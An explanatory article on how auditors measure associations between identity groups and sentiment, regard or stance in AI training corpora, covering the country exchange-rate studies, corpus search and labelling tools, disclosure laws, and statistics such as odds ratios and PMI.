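# Auditing AI training data for links between identity and stance, and when changing the data reduces bias

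## What these audits look for and why

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. Most of that text comes from the web, where people write differently about different groups, countries and causes. For example, one nationality may be mentioned mostly in crime reports and another mostly in recipes. Auditors search training data for such patterns. They look for identity markers (words, names, dialect features or image cues that signal a group) and test whether favourable or hostile text is more common around some markers than others. Statisticians call such a link an association, meaning that one label is more common when another is present than when it is absent.

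Researchers run these audits largely to find out whether the leanings that models show came from the training text. If they did, a developer could in principle reduce them by changing the text. Otherwise, changing the text may be wasted effort.

### Lives by country

In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used language models' answers to calculate "exchange rates" between human lives in different countries. In the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a life in the United States was worth much less than one in China, and a life in China was worth less than one in Pakistan. About ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

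The researchers derived that number from GPT-4o's choices; the model never stated it. They first described two states of the world in a prompt, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, since the order of the options can affect the answer. This gave a percentage for each pair. For example, the model might choose outcome x over outcome y in 70% of trials.

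Next they look for a set of scores that would reproduce all the percentages at once. Each outcome gets an average score μ, its utility, and a spread σ that allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that x beats y is then

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. A 70% win rate needs a gap of about half the combined spread.

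The last step brings in quantities. The researchers fit a curve to the scores for saving different numbers of people, N, in the same country:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Because utility is logarithmic in N, every doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. The exchange rate is the number of lives in country X that have the same utility as one life in country Y. If the two countries' utility curves have the same slope a, this number is e raised to the power (b_Y − b_X)/a, so a rate of ten to one corresponds to a difference b_Y − b_X of about 2.3 times a.

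That calculation deserves some suspicion because the gap between scores is in an exponent, so a modest gap can produce a very large ratio, and the flatter the curve, the larger the ratio. If a model's answers depended on the country's name and hardly at all on the number of people, its curve would be very flat and its exchange rates enormous. Mazeika and colleagues dropped cases where the curve fitted badly, but that would not necessarily remove cases like this, because a flat curve can still fit well.

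Critics objected to the forced choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare every pair of the eleven countries from the original analysis, in both directions, on two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the uneven valuations reappeared. On a five-point scale with a midpoint of "No preference", GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all eleven countries tied. Other models also often choose neutral answers. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered neutral options to 24 models, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers to direct questions about preferences were neutral.

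Khan and colleagues take their result to mean that the ranking was largely a product of the question format. But the midpoint may instead have hidden a real leaning, because developers train assistants to be even-handed and a midpoint lets them answer that way. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny having such a preference when asked directly. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right, but a leaning that appears only under a forced choice could still matter in a task with no midpoint, such as choosing between two applicants.

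A later reply, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026), kept the forced choice but varied the setting. The researchers put pairwise questions to five models (GPT-4o was not among them), either with no task or while the model was supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. One experiment compared 15 countries on traits that ranged from "better vibes" to life expectancy. They compared every pair of settings for each model and trait, and the country preferences differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Rewording the questions had a much smaller effect. On Llama-3.3-70B, paraphrases made a difference in 10% of tests and changes of setting in 37%. Relative to their own averages, all five models moved towards the Global South in the video script and towards the Global North with the bare question, which earlier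 studies had used and treated as neutral.

In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the utility method on 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions. The overall ranking was similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings (1 would mean identical rankings). Among the outcomes about human life, the correlation was lower, averaging 0.88 and falling to 0.71 for the worst pair of settings. Exchange rates varied most. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This variation makes it hard to treat any single exchange rate as a fixed property of a model. The 2.47 figure is not an error bar for the ten-to-one result, though, because they calculated rates by dividing one utility by another rather than by reading quantities off a logarithmic curve.

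It is also doubtful that such scores have much bearing on a model's other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work when the work is tied to an outcome with a high fitted utility, such as lives saved in a particular country. Across 8,400 blind quality comparisons, the main result was null, even though the outcomes differed substantially in utility.

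When GPT-4o is asked a question without added context and given no neutral option, its choices favor some countries over others. Two teams found this using different methods, and the pattern still needs explaining. But the claim that GPT-4o "values" an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one is too strong.

### The text or the later training

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or a missing word across the pretraining corpus, which for a large model contains trillions of words. The resulting base model can continue any text plausibly, but it has not been specifically trained to answer questions helpfully or decline to answer them. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better.

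A model could learn to favor some countries over others at either stage of training. Web pages might describe deaths in one country as tragedies but only report the number of deaths in another. Or the people who wrote and judged the example answers might have rewarded sympathy for poorer countries, and the model might have applied that pattern to a question about saving lives that they never had in mind.

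Mazeika and colleagues lean towards pretraining as the explanation. They found that the utilities of different models grow more alike as the models get larger, and they suggest overlapping pretraining data as the likely reason. They did not test this hypothesis, which concerns convergence in general rather than the country ranking. Trhlik and colleagues also lean towards pretraining as the explanation for sensitivity to context, because this sensitivity appears in models from three countries. Neither argument is strong, since developers in different countries also use similar post-training methods.

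*Value Drifts* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It tracked the stances that models express through the steps of post-training, using questions such as whether a country should stop immigration. Training on example answers changed the models' stances most, quickly moving them towards those in the examples. The matter was still under study as of October 2026. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) took base models through five routes of post-training and varied the mixture of data.

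The obvious check is to ask the base model and the finished assistant the same questions. Outsiders cannot do this for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published its base model or training corpus.

### Sentiment, regard and stance

Before anyone can look for a leaning in text, they have to say what would count as one. Three measures are in common use, and they come apart more often than one might expect. Take this sentence:

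"After a miserable winter of deaths and shortages, the hospital should hire more nurses from Nigeria."

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is overall, whatever it is about. The example sentence has negative sentiment because it mentions misery, deaths and shortages. Regard is how positively or negatively a text presents a particular group or person. The sentence presents Nigerian nurses neither well nor badly, so its regard for them is neutral. Stance is whether a text supports or opposes a stated position. The sentence's stance on "the hospital should recruit from Nigeria" is supportive.

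An auditor who measured only sentiment would count this sentence as another negative one near the word "Nigeria". With enough sentences like it, the auditor would report that the corpus is hostile to Nigerians, when it actually contains a lot of writing about overstretched hospitals. Measuring stance has a different problem, because a sentence has no stance until someone writes down the position it is judged against. If the auditor reworded the position as "the hospital should train local staff instead", the same sentence would have the opposite stance.

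### Three claims that need separate evidence

Anyone who attributes the country ranking to the training data and proposes to correct it by changing that data is making three claims: the corpus contains an association, the model repeats the association because of the corpus, and changing the corpus removes the association from the model. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often move from one to the next without it.

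To show that a corpus contains an association, an auditor needs the corpus and a sound way of labelling and counting, but not a model. For the exchange rates, the auditor would have to show that the text treats deaths in Pakistan differently from deaths in the United States, on a measure fixed in advance.

When an association is strong in the corpus and the model's answers lean the same way, the two are correlated, but the corpus may not be the cause. Post-training could have produced the same leaning independently, or a confounder, a third factor that influences both, could explain the correlation. Better evidence comes from training two models that differ only in the text they learn from and comparing their answers.

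The only direct way to test whether changing the data reduces bias is to train a model on the changed corpus and measure that model's bias, preferably after post-training, since people use the finished assistant. The change can fail even when the audit correctly identified the source of the bias. For example, if every hostile sentence that names a nationality is deleted, the model may still learn the hostility from text that mentions surnames, city names or dishes linked to that nationality. The change can also work when the audit was wrong about the source, if it adds enough favourable text to offset a bias that arose elsewhere. A second audit may find that the cleaned corpus no longer contains the association, but that doesn't show how a model trained on it will behave.

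### What outsiders can open

For the most widely used models, nobody outside the company has the training text. Auditors therefore work on a few open collections, which they have searched for political, national and ethnic leanings. Google built C4 to train its T5 models by cleaning a portion of Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web. EleutherAI, a research group, assembled The Pile from 22 sources, including academic papers, books and computer code. RefinedWeb is the filtered web text used to train the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which has released part of it. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, holds about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). CulturaX covers 167 languages. The LAION collections, which pair links to web images with their captions, were used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

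Dolma and The Pile are especially useful because an auditor can examine the text and also test open models trained on exactly that text. The early OLMo models were trained on Dolma, and the Pythia models on The Pile.

Outsiders learn about the training data of closed models mainly through a European law. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a fixed template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must give the size of the data in broad ranges, name the large public datasets, and list the top 10% of the web domains from which the provider collected text (smaller firms may list fewer). The Commission counts non-discrimination among the rights that the summaries should help people exercise, but the template has no field for how much of the text concerns a given group or how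 the text treats that group.

Providers were slow to comply. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement could begin.

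Many more summaries are now available. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists and grades 80 of them. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one. The best grades go to small, open projects. The French company Pleias has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss Apertus model scores slightly lower. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+.

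OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) illustrates a D+ for usefulness. It puts the text at more than ten trillion tokens and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. The template asks for the most relevant domains, but OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The summary describes "strong English coverage" but gives no proportions for languages. It mentions filtering for quality and safety but doesn't give the rules. An auditor could not work out from this how much of the text concerns Pakistan or what it says about the country.

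California has had a training-data disclosure law since January 2026, but it has not helped much. Orr (2026) finds in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the early statements are broad and vague, and that they provide no way to compare how a dataset might affect particular populations. In March, a federal court rejected the AI company xAI's challenge to the law, and xAI is appealing.

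The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and that it contacted developers who had published no summary of their training data. The requests mainly concern copyright, and answers that satisfy a publisher may not help someone measure how a corpus describes Pakistanis. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4o.

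## Finding mentions of a group and labelling what the text says about it

A collection such as Dolma contains three trillion tokens, too many for an auditor to read. The auditor therefore has to choose which text to examine, find the passages that mention the groups in question, and give each passage a label such as "negative". Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the results. If half of the "Asian" passages are about noodles rather than people, the results will be misleading even if every label is correct.

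### Drawing a sample

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied several training collections, the largest about four terabytes. Labelling all of it would have cost too much, so they drew 500,000 documents from that collection and 200,000 from most of the others.

They used reservoir sampling, an algorithm that draws a uniform random sample in a single pass, without knowing in advance how many documents there are. To draw N documents, the program keeps the first N it reads. It then keeps each later document, number i, with probability N/i, and whenever it keeps one, it discards a randomly chosen document from the N it already holds. Early documents are more likely to be kept when first read but face more chances of being discarded later, so all documents are equally likely to be in the final sample.

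The two effects cancel exactly. Document i gets in with probability N/i. At each later step j, the chance that it loses its place is (N/j) · (1/N) = 1/j, so it survives that step with probability (j − 1)/j. Multiplied together up to the last document, number T, these fractions collapse to i/T, which gives

P(document i is in the final sample) = (N/i) · (i/T) = N/T

for every document after the first N. Those first N start inside the reservoir and end up with the same N/T.

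A sample like this works well for common content. After dropping non-English text, Ceron and colleagues had 473,837 documents from the largest collection, and more than 28,000 of them leaned politically one way or the other. Rarely mentioned groups are much harder to measure. Suppose one document in 5,000 names a particular nationality. A sample of 500,000 documents then contains about 100 that name it. If 15 of those are negative, the estimated negative rate is 15%, with a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 7 points in each direction, from roughly 8% to 22%. For the difference between two groups of this size, the margin is about 10 points, because both rates are uncertain. To estimate a single rate to within one point, the auditor would need about 4,900 documents that name the nationality, and therefore a sample of about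 24.5 million.

Many groups are rarer than that. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Their classifier flagged 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data behind Meta's first Llama models. At that rate, a sample of 500,000 documents would contain about 35 flagged ones.

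A large sample can also give a less precise estimate than its size suggests. Drawing whole files is quicker than drawing single documents, but documents in the same file may resemble each other, and then each one adds less information. Deas and colleagues drew files containing 176 million documents from RedPajama-v2, a later and larger collection, yet their estimate for the share of African American Language was 0.18%, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points. If they had drawn the same number of documents one by one, the margin would have been below 0.001 percentage points.

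To get enough passages about rarely mentioned groups, an auditor can first find the mentions of each group and then sample the same number for each, say 10,000. The estimates are then about equally precise for every group. But the sample no longer shows how often the corpus mentions each group, so the auditor has to count that separately. Both the sampling and the counting require a search of the whole corpus.

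### Searching the whole corpus

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built a toolkit with two functions, count and search. The count function runs through every document in parallel and returns statistics, such as the number of documents from each web domain. The search function uses an index made with the search engine Elasticsearch to return the documents that contain a word or phrase and the number of times it occurs. It accepts Boolean queries, such as a search for documents that contain "Pakistani" and "nurse" but not "cricket". Running all of the toolkit's analyses once on C4 cost about $443 in rented computing. That excludes the search index, which can take days to build and is expensive to keep running.

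*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made counting phrases much faster by using a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "Nigerian nurses" begins are next to each other in this list, so the program only has to find the first and the last to calculate the count. On RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Infini-gram covers five trillion tokens from Dolma, RedPajama, The Pile and C4, and can also retrieve the documents that contain a phrase or a combination of phrases.

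The drawback is storage, since the RedPajama index alone takes up about 10 terabytes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the text and index together to 44% of the original text's size. It indexes 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. It also returns counts and documents, but it can take a few seconds, while the older system is almost instant.

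These tools match exact strings, so a search for "Pakistani nurses" misses "Pakistani hospital nurses". Elasticsearch can find such variants if the index is set up for it. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, used it to index 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens behind the Swiss Apertus models, with support for approximate matching and Boolean queries. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, represented words as vectors, so that words used in similar ways count as near matches. Their search also tolerates added or missing words, and usually takes less than 0.3 seconds on 1.4 trillion tokens. In one of their examples, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. But "Pakistani" and "Indian" also occur in similar contexts, so a search like this for one group could easily return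 sentences about the other.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, using a model's answer as the query. It finds the stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data of the OLMo model that wrote it, keeps the longest and most unusual, and shows up to ten documents for each, in about 4.5 seconds. The developers warn against treating these documents as the cause of the answer. They are also a poor basis for an audit, since ten documents chosen for shared wording may be unlike the thousands of others that mention the same group.

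### Recognising a mention

Most auditors find mentions of a group by searching for a list of keywords. This takes little compute, and anyone can check the list. But words have several senses, so a search for "blind" also finds blind dates, and a search for "Christian" finds photographers named Christian. Keyword searches also miss texts that identify a group in some other way. For example, an article about a Nigerian minister may give the minister's name but never use the word "Nigerian".

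Writers tend to leave out a group label when they take it for granted. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined 6.5 million entries about people in Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Only 0.23% of the entries stated a sexual orientation, and 75.5% of those orientations were something other than heterosexual. That share is unrealistically high because editors rarely record that someone is heterosexual. If the same habit holds in ordinary prose, sentences that call somebody "white" or "heterosexual" come disproportionately from stories in which that fact matters.

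A program can instead recognise people's names and look up who they are. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) built a reference list of 10.8 million people, mostly from Wikidata, with their gender, country of birth, citizenship and ethnic minority where known. Their pipeline uses a language-processing program to mark every personal name in the text, then searches Wikipedia for each name and discards names that do not closely match a page title. It retrieves the matching Wikidata entries for the remaining names and keeps only people on the reference list.

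They ran this on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. An average sample produced 128,025 linked names:

- 85,276 Western men
- 22,185 Western women
- 15,272 "post-colonial" men, a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans
- 5,292 post-colonial women

This method identifies the Nigerian minister, but it misses nearly everyone without a Wikipedia page, and few people have one. It can also confuse an unknown person with a famous one of the same name, and it depends on what volunteers have recorded. In Kronk's data, 38% of the entries included a citizenship and 1.2% an ethnicity, and 71% of those with a recorded gender were men. Men make up 79% of the names that Stranisci and Hardmeier linked, and some of that imbalance must come from the database rather than the web. For an audit of ethnic groups, the shortage of recorded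 ethnicities is the more serious obstacle. Four groups (African American, Han Chinese, Ashkenazi Jewish and Euro-American) account for about two thirds of the entries with a recorded ethnicity, which leaves very few entries for any other group.

Dialect detection finds text written by members of a group, or at least in their way of speaking, whether or not the text mentions the group. Deas and colleagues used an existing classifier that estimates how closely a document's language matches that of different American demographic groups. They asked three native speakers of African American Language with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts, mostly ones the classifier had flagged with high probability. The classifier did badly. The annotators found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts it had given a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those it had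 given a probability above 90%.

Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or musicians' names. A classifier that has learned which words go with which speakers treats "Lil Wayne" as a strong sign of the dialect. Keeping only the most confident predictions would therefore have made the results worse. Some texts had real features of the dialect but came from companies' social media accounts, so those features don't guarantee a genuine speaker. The method also misses Black Americans who write in mainstream English, as most people do in a job application or a scientific paper.

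### From keywords to scores

Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM, in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025), tried to keep the speed of keyword search while removing most of the false hits. They drew up 97 keywords in ten classes: nationality (63 keywords), race or ethnicity (seven), religion, disability, gender and sexuality, economic status, fertility, diet, physical traits and place of residence. There are no keywords for age, marital status or political belief.

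For each keyword, the researchers wrote a short definition, or gloss, such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity". A small language model then classifies whether a sentence uses the keyword in that sense. It should accept "a group of Asian visitors" and reject "traditional Asian cuisine". To train it, they took 1,000 sentences per keyword from Common Crawl and labelled them with a much larger model, Mixtral-8x22B. Training a small model to reproduce a large one's answers is called distillation, and it makes sense here because the large model would be too expensive to run on millions of sentences.

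The small model agreed with the large one moderately well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). When people labelled sentences for a few of the keywords, they agreed with each other and with the models at similar levels, between 0.56 and 0.70. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the task itself, since it isn't always clear whether a sentence about "rural schools" refers to rural people.

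The second model classifies regard as positive, neutral or negative. An earlier regard classifier was trained only on template sentences such as "XYZ was regarded as ...", which are unlike web text. Udagawa and colleagues instead had another Mixtral model label up to 50,000 real sentences per keyword, then trained their small model on those labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.91 over all sentences and 0.82 when each category counted equally. The gap suggests that it does worse on the rarer categories. Two Mixtral models also supplied the answers for this test, so the scores measure how well the small model copies Mixtral and give little evidence of whether Mixtral is right.

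The researchers applied both models to sentences from more than three million English documents in Common Crawl, using up to 100,000 sentences per keyword. They then asked which words stand out near each group. Their baseline is a frequency score for a word w and a group a:

F(w, a) = p(w | a) / [average of p(w | a′) over all groups a′ in the class]

Here p(w | a) is the probability that a sentence mentioning group a contains the word w. If "hospitality" appears in four of every 10,000 sentences that mention Arabs and in one of every 10,000 on average across the groups, its score for "arab" is 4.

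The second score adds regard. For a label r (positive, neutral or negative) it is

S(w, a, r) = min( F(w, a), p(r | w, a) / [average of p(r′ | w, a) over the three labels r′] )

The three probabilities in the second term add up to 1, so their average is always one third, and the term is three times the share of sentences with label r. Because the score is the smaller of the two terms, a word scores high only if both terms are high. For example, if "terrorist" is four times as common near "arab" as on average, and 80% of those sentences are negative, the terms are 4 and 2.4, so its negative score is 2.4. If "collar" is just as overrepresented near "white", because of white-collar jobs, but only 10% of the sentences are negative, its negative score is 0.3 and it ranks lower.

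Some of the highest-ranking words for three groups were:

| Keyword | Frequency alone | With positive regard | With negative regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| arab | Palestinian, Israeli, Syrian, Lebanon | astronaut, generosity, poets, hospitality | terrorist, assaults, bomb, destruction |
| black | unarmed, Starbucks, brutality, custody | uplifting, creatives, Pulitzer, congresswoman | fatally, cops, breathe, misconduct |
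| white | supremacist, collar, privileged, settlers | teammates, educated, loving, blues | supremacist, racists, mob, murdered |

For "arab", frequency alone mostly brings up the names of countries and peoples, which don't help identify stereotypes. Adding regard brings up "generosity" and "terrorist". The researchers checked this against SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about nationalities that people have rated for offensiveness. Across 53 nationalities, the score that included regard found more of the listed stereotypes, both positive and negative. At best, its top 500 words contained 47% of them, compared with 25% for frequency alone.

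Many of the negative words listed for "black" seem to come from news about police killings ("breathe" is presumably from "I can't breathe"), where the Black person is often the victim. The instructions to Mixtral described negative regard in terms of bad character, lack of ability and crime, so a sentence about a victim should normally have been labelled neutral. The classifier may have mislabelled such sentences, or they may also have described suspects, and the scores can't show which.

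The formula compares a word's negative share with one third, not with the same word's negative share near other groups. If 80% of sentences containing "terrorist" are negative whichever group they mention, the word still gets a high negative score for the group it appears with most.

"White" had the largest share of negative sentences of the seven racial and ethnic keywords, at over 20%. This may reflect hostility, but it could also arise if writers mainly mention that someone is white when race is the subject or when they are describing a suspect.

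Udagawa and colleagues then tried rebalancing the corpus, changing its proportions to make its treatment of groups more similar. They deleted negative sentences until at most 1% of the sentences for each group were negative. The probability of "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19% of its former value, and that of "racists" to 18%. For "arab", the probability of "terrorist" fell to 46% of its former value and that of "assaults" to 26%, while those of "generosity" and "hospitality" rose slightly, to as much as 112%.

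These changes are large, but the procedure nearly guarantees them, because deleting negative sentences also deletes the words that occur mostly in them. If about 20% of the "white" sentences were originally negative, the fall to 19% implies that nearly nine in ten "white" sentences containing "supremacist" were labelled negative. The method is still more selective than deleting every sentence with an offensive word. It keeps a sentence saying that not every white person is racist, although it may delete an accurate news report of a racist assault by three white men.

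The researchers put off training a model on the resulting corpus because of the cost, so their test shows only that the corpus changed.

### Word lists, classifiers and prompted models

The IBM pipeline labels text with trained classifiers. An older, simpler method gives each word a fixed sentiment value and averages the values over a sentence. Elazar and colleagues used this method on sentences containing terms for gender, religion and race in nine collections. Most terms were neutral or weakly positive, but terms containing "black" were more negative in every collection.

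The Pile's creators had earlier found weakly negative sentiment for most such terms. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the averaging, because they scored whole sentences, whereas the earlier analysis scored only the words that most often appeared near each term. If so, a choice that few readers would notice changed the sign of the result. Both methods also measure sentiment rather than regard, so they would give the sentence about Nigerian nurses a lower score because it mentions a miserable winter.

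Word lists and classifiers can disagree by a huge margin. Elazar and colleagues looked for toxic language with each:

| Collection | Documents flagged by word list | Documents flagged by classifier |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.01% | 5.75% |
| OpenWebText | 13.8% | 16.47% |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 17.0% | 9.56% |

C4's creators had already removed pages that contained words from a blocklist, so a second, similar list matched almost nothing. The classifier still flagged one document in 17, perhaps because people can be abusive without using a listed word. Among academic papers, the list flagged more documents than the classifier did. A paper about slurs or sexual health can contain many listed words without being abusive.

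A classifier takes context into account, but it can fail on text unlike its training examples. Ceron and colleagues found that small models trained to recognise political leaning performed poorly on documents from their collections, so they prompted much larger language models instead and combined the answers of two. Prompting lets an auditor define a new label in a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of examples. It is also far slower and more expensive per document, so Ceron and colleagues needed a sample, and the IBM team used its large models only to produce training labels.

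Prompted models may themselves be biased, because they were trained on much the same web text that the auditor wants to examine. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral's judgements could be biased, and a small model distilled from Mixtral would inherit that bias. Random errors mostly make differences between groups harder to detect, but errors that affect one group more than another can create an apparent difference by themselves.

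The best protection is to compare the labels with human labels on text from the corpus itself, because results from another kind of text can be a poor guide. Ceron and colleagues combined two models, which together found 67% of the politically slanted articles in a set of American news, averaged over left and right, but 85% of the slanted documents in a set drawn from Dolma. Udagawa and colleagues compared their labels for whether a sentence mentions a group with human labels, for a few of their keywords. They reported no such comparison for regard, which their main results depend on.

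## Testing whether identity and stance go together

Once every sentence has a group and a label, the auditor can count how often the two occur together. Suppose an audit produces these invented counts for two groups, A and B:

| | Negative | Not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences naming A | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| Sentences naming B | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |
| All sentences | 2,700 | 17,300 | 20,000 |

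The calculation is the same whether "negative" means hostility toward a group or opposition to a stated position, such as "the country should admit more people from this group".

### How large the association is

Auditors summarise a table like this with several different numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 15% − 12% | 3 points | How many more sentences in every 100 are negative for A than for B? |
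| Rate ratio | 15% / 12% | 1.25 | How many times as common are negative sentences for A? |
| Odds ratio | (1,500/8,500) / (1,200/8,800) | 1.29 | How do the odds of a negative sentence compare? |
| Pointwise mutual information | log₂(7.5% / (50% × 13.5%)) | 0.15 bits | How much more often do A and "negative" coincide than if they were unrelated? |
| z-score | 3 points / 0.48 points | 6.2 | How many standard errors is the difference from zero? |

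All but the z-score measure effect size, which is how large the association is. The z-score measures how strong the evidence is that the association is not zero.

The difference and the rate ratio are the easiest to explain, and a reader needs both. If 0.15% of the sentences about A and 0.12% of those about B were negative, the rate ratio would still be 1.25, but the difference would be only three sentences in 10,000.

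The odds of a negative sentence are the number of negative sentences divided by the number of others. The odds ratio is close to the rate ratio when the label is rare, but the difference grows as the label becomes more common. If 75% of the sentences about A and 60% of those about B were negative, the rate ratio would again be 1.25, but the odds ratio would be 2, which doesn't mean that sentences about A are negative twice as often. Auditors still use the odds ratio because it doesn't depend on how many sentences of each kind they sample. If they collect extra negative sentences because those are scarce, both groups' rates change, but the odds ratio stays the same on average.

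Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. A score of zero means no association. In the table, 50% of sentences are about A and 13.5% are negative, so 6.75% would be both if the two were unrelated. The actual share is 7.5%, which is 1.11 times as large. PMI is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, which is 0.15 here.

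PMI is awkward for comparing groups because it depends on each group's share of the table. Suppose there were 90,000 sentences about B instead of 10,000, still with 12% negative. The PMI of A with "negative" would rise from 0.15 to 0.29 bits, even though the share of negative sentences about each group had not changed. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) removes this problem by subtracting one group's PMI from the other's. The overall share of negative sentences cancels out, leaving the logarithm of the rate ratio. With the original 10,000 sentences about B, B has a PMI of −0.17 with "negative", so the gap is 0.32 bits, which is log₂ 1.25.

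They applied this to English Wikipedia and found that "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words, such as "she" and "daughter", as near male ones. These simple counts did about as well as the word vectors, or embeddings, that many earlier studies had compared. The counts had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of women in each American occupation, compared with 0.71 for two kinds of embedding. Counts are also easier to check, since embeddings can link two words that never appear together.

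### Why rare words come out on top

An auditor may rank thousands of words by their PMI with group A instead of starting with a label. Rare words then fill the top of the list. Suppose a misspelling occurs once in the 20,000 sentences, in a sentence about A. It had a 50% chance of landing there, yet its PMI with A is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. That is the highest score any word can get in this table and more than six times the score of the label "negative".

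Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, explains the underlying problem, which Ted Dunning had pointed out. A corpus ten times as large would contain roughly ten times as many words that occur only once or twice, and most of them would be missing from the smaller corpus, so a single occurrence is very weak evidence of how common a word is.

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum count. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) ranked words by their PMI with terms for gender, race and age, and kept only those that occurred with a term at least three times. This removes the misspelling, but the top of the list may then fill with words that barely meet the minimum. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, suspect that this happened to a well-known list of baby names that best signal educated parents. A name had to be used at least ten times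 to be listed, and many of the listed names were probably used about ten times.

Auditors can also group related words or captions into topics, which gives larger counts but makes the scores depend on the grouping. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) calculated the PMI between identity groups and caption topics in a large collection of images, and the scores shifted with the threshold for merging similar topics. The researchers repeated the calculation at several thresholds and ranked topics by their summed scores.

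Smoothing adds a small amount, such as 0.5, to every count. The misspelling's counts of 1 and 0 become 1.5 and 0.5, so its ratio falls from infinity to 3. That is still far above 1.25, and Monroe and colleagues found that obscure words dominated their lists even after smoothing.

Their own method also takes the uncertainty of each word into account. For a word w, it calculates a log-odds ratio with added counts,

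δ = ln[ (y_A + α) / (n_A + α₀ − y_A − α) ] − ln[ (y_B + α) / (n_B + α₀ − y_B − α) ]

and divides it by its approximate standard error, √(1/(y_A + α) + 1/(y_B + α)). Here y_A is the number of times the word appears in text about A, n_A is the total number of words in that text, α is the count added for this word, and α₀ is the sum of the added counts for all words. Assume equal amounts of text about each group and an α of 0.5. The misspelling has a large log-odds ratio, 1.10, but its standard error is 1.63, so its z-score is only 0.7. A word that appears 1,500 times near A and 1,200 times near B has a log-odds ratio of 0.22 and a standard error of 0.039, which gives a z-score of 5.8.

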